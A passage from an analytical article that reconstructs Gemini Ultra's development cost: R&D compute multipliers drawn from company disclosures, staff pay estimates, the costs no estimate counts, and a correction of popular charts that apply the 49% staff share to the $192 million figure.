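Later evidence suggests that the range is too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Turning these shares into multipliers and applying them to Gemini Ultra's $30 million gives:

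| Evidence | Multiplier | Computing for Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's infrastructure | 1.5 | $45 million |
| OPT-175B | 2 | $60 million |
| Median in the 2024 paper | 2.2 | $66 million |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | $81 million |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | about $130 million |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | about $240 million |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | about $310 million |

The company figures also include research spending on models that are never released and on ideas that are used only in later models. It's debatable how much of that spending belongs to any one release.

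The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. News reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion for research. Most of the final-run spending is for one model, GPT-4.5, and Epoch had to guess the size of its cluster, the length of the run and the price. That run would have cost about $1.2 billion, instead of roughly $400 million, if all three were at the high end of Epoch's ranges. Even then, OpenAI's multiplier would be about 4.

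There are two other reasons to think 2.2 is low for Gemini Ultra. First, OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, and a team copying a known design can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu make this argument about companies behind the frontier, though their three data points are too few to settle it. The argument applies only in part to Gemini Ultra, because Google was partly catching up with GPT-4. Second, the GPT-3 and BLOOM figures count arithmetic operations, while the cost depends on chip-hours. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they cost more per operation.

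The multiplier can be far higher for an unusual design. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the computing behind Moshi, a speech model. Final runs used between 0.9% and 15.5% of the total, depending on the part of the model and the phase of training. The share was highest by far for the language model, the most standard part. Gemini Ultra is closer to a standard language model than Moshi is, so a multiplier of 50 or 100 isn't a serious possibility, but 4 seems at least as plausible to me as 2.2.

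### People, time and pay

The staff estimate is a product of four numbers:

staff pay = contributors × share of working time × yearly compensation × years of development

Google's technical report lists 941 contributors to Gemini, against 284 for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3. For the other three models they studied, Cottier and colleagues assumed that each contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full time on the model, with a median of 20%. For Gemini Ultra, they used a different share for each role in the list. They counted each of the 428 people in the lowest category, "Contributors", at about 1% of full time.

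The pay estimate averages data from two salary websites, one covering Google's software engineers and the other covering AI staff at many companies. Base salary is $140,000 to $160,000, plus 25–40% for taxes and benefits. Equity, meaning pay in company shares, adds $35,000 to $490,000. The median total is $330,000 a year, with a 90% interval of $210,000 to $690,000. The estimate is probably more reliable for Google than for OpenAI in its early years, when the value of its equity was very uncertain.

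The development period runs from the first experiments to publication. The estimate includes researchers, engineers and their managers, but not operations staff or data center employees.

### The total for Gemini Ultra

Staff pay comes to 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share of the four models. The lowest is 29%. The dollar total below is a reconstruction:

$30 million × 2.2 = $66 million of computing

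$66 million ÷ 0.51 = $129 million in total, of which $63 million is staff pay

Multiplying the $40 million cost of GPT-4's final run by the same factor of 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the $90 million that Cottier and colleagues give for its hardware over the whole of development.

| Component | Share | Amount (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff, including equity | 49% | $63 million |
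| AI chips | 23% | $30 million |
| Other server parts | 15% | $19 million |
| Network between servers | 9% | $12 million |
| Electricity | 4% | $5 million |
| Total | 100% | $129 million |

With staff pay held at $63 million, the total is about $100 million for a multiplier of 1.2 and about $180 million for a multiplier of 4. The uncertainty is wider than that range, because the $30 million being multiplied has a 90% interval of $6 million to $150 million. OpenAI's multiplier of 10.4 would bring the total to about $375 million.

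Leaving out equity reduces the staff share to 19–33% across the four models. Gemini Ultra is presumably at the top of that range, since the same pay assumptions apply to all four. At 33%, staff would cost about $33 million and the whole project about $100 million. Equity is a cost to Google's shareholders, so the total that includes it better measures what the model cost, but the lower total is closer to the cash Google spent.

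### Is 49% too high?

Cottier and colleagues think research staff's share of the total cost is unusually high for a frontier model, partly because Google gets its TPUs cheaply, which lowers computing costs. The other reason they give is that the contributor list, from which they have to infer working time, is very long.

The low cost of TPUs is enough to explain the gap. If TPUs had cost as much as equivalent GPUs, the final run would have cost $63 million instead of about $30 million. Computing for the whole project would have cost about $139 million, and the same staff costs would have made up only 31% of the total, near the bottom of the range for the four models.

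Nearly half the people on the list account for very little of the staff cost. At $330,000 per person-year, $63 million pays for about 190 person-years of work. The 428 people in the lowest category, at 1% of full time, account for only about four of those if development took a year. The other 513 would have to supply the rest, which means spending about 36% of their time on the model, or 55% if development took only eight months. Either figure is believable for people in the more senior roles on the list.

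Counting the 428 at 20% of full time, the median for the other models, would add about $27 million for a year's work, so they don't explain any overestimate of staff costs. If the estimate is too high, a more likely reason is that the list covers the whole Gemini family, including people who worked on the Gemini app. Attributing all of their time to Ultra is an accounting choice, since some of it went into Pro, Nano and the app.

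Company accounts allow a rough comparison. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending shows that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in nine months, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in six months. Staff made up 25% of the total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, well below Gemini Ultra's 49%, even though the two companies' staff figures include employees outside research. But MiniMax rents its computing, as Z.ai mostly does, so their computing bills include a cloud company's margin, while the $66 million for Gemini Ultra does not.

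Ben Cottier expects labor's share to shrink if companies keep using more computing power to train models, according to TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*. The four models don't show this decline yet. The share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

Cottier and colleagues call this the most comprehensive of their three methods, but they don't recommend it as the default until there is more evidence about how companies develop models. That caution is justified because the multiplier and the working time are both guesses for Gemini Ultra, and together they determine most of the $129 million.

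### Costs that no estimate counts

The development estimate still leaves out the data center buildings and the people who run them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of a large AI data center. Applying that ratio to Gemini Ultra suggests another $15–35 million, depending on whether the 60% includes the network. The true amount could be higher, because cheaper TPUs don't need less building space or cooling.

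Financing costs are also missing. At 10% a year, they come to $8 million for the final run, or about $18 million when the multiplier is applied to include the experiments.

None of the three estimates includes the cost of acquiring training data. Google has not disclosed what it paid for data, and developers have collected most training text from the public internet for almost nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

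Across 64 language models, they found that paying writers for the training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. Their method can't be applied to Gemini Ultra because it needs the size of the dataset, which Google has kept secret. The sum would also represent what they argue developers owe writers, not an expense that Google paid.

### The 49% does not belong to the $192 million

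Some popular charts apply the staff share to the wrong total. In its chart of the 2025 AI Index figures, Voronoi put Gemini Ultra's cost at $192 million and attributed up to 49% of it to research staff, 23% to chips and 15% to other server parts. Visual Capitalist repeats the claim in a longer *Charted* article. Both publishers correctly say that the $192 million is based on cloud rental prices.

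Those percentages are shares of the development estimate, so the 49% for research staff represents $63 million. Applying it to the $192 million estimate, which includes no pay for Google's researchers, would wrongly give $94 million.

Adding staff pay to the rental-price figure would not fix this, because it would produce a fourth estimate with a different meaning. The $192 million plus $63 million of staff pay comes to $255 million, of which staff pay is 25%, but this still leaves out the experiments. Pricing the experiments at rental rates too, with the multiplier of 2.2, raises computing to about $420 million and the total to about $480 million, and reduces the share for staff pay to 13%. That total would be a rough guess at what a company without its own chips would have paid to develop a similar model.
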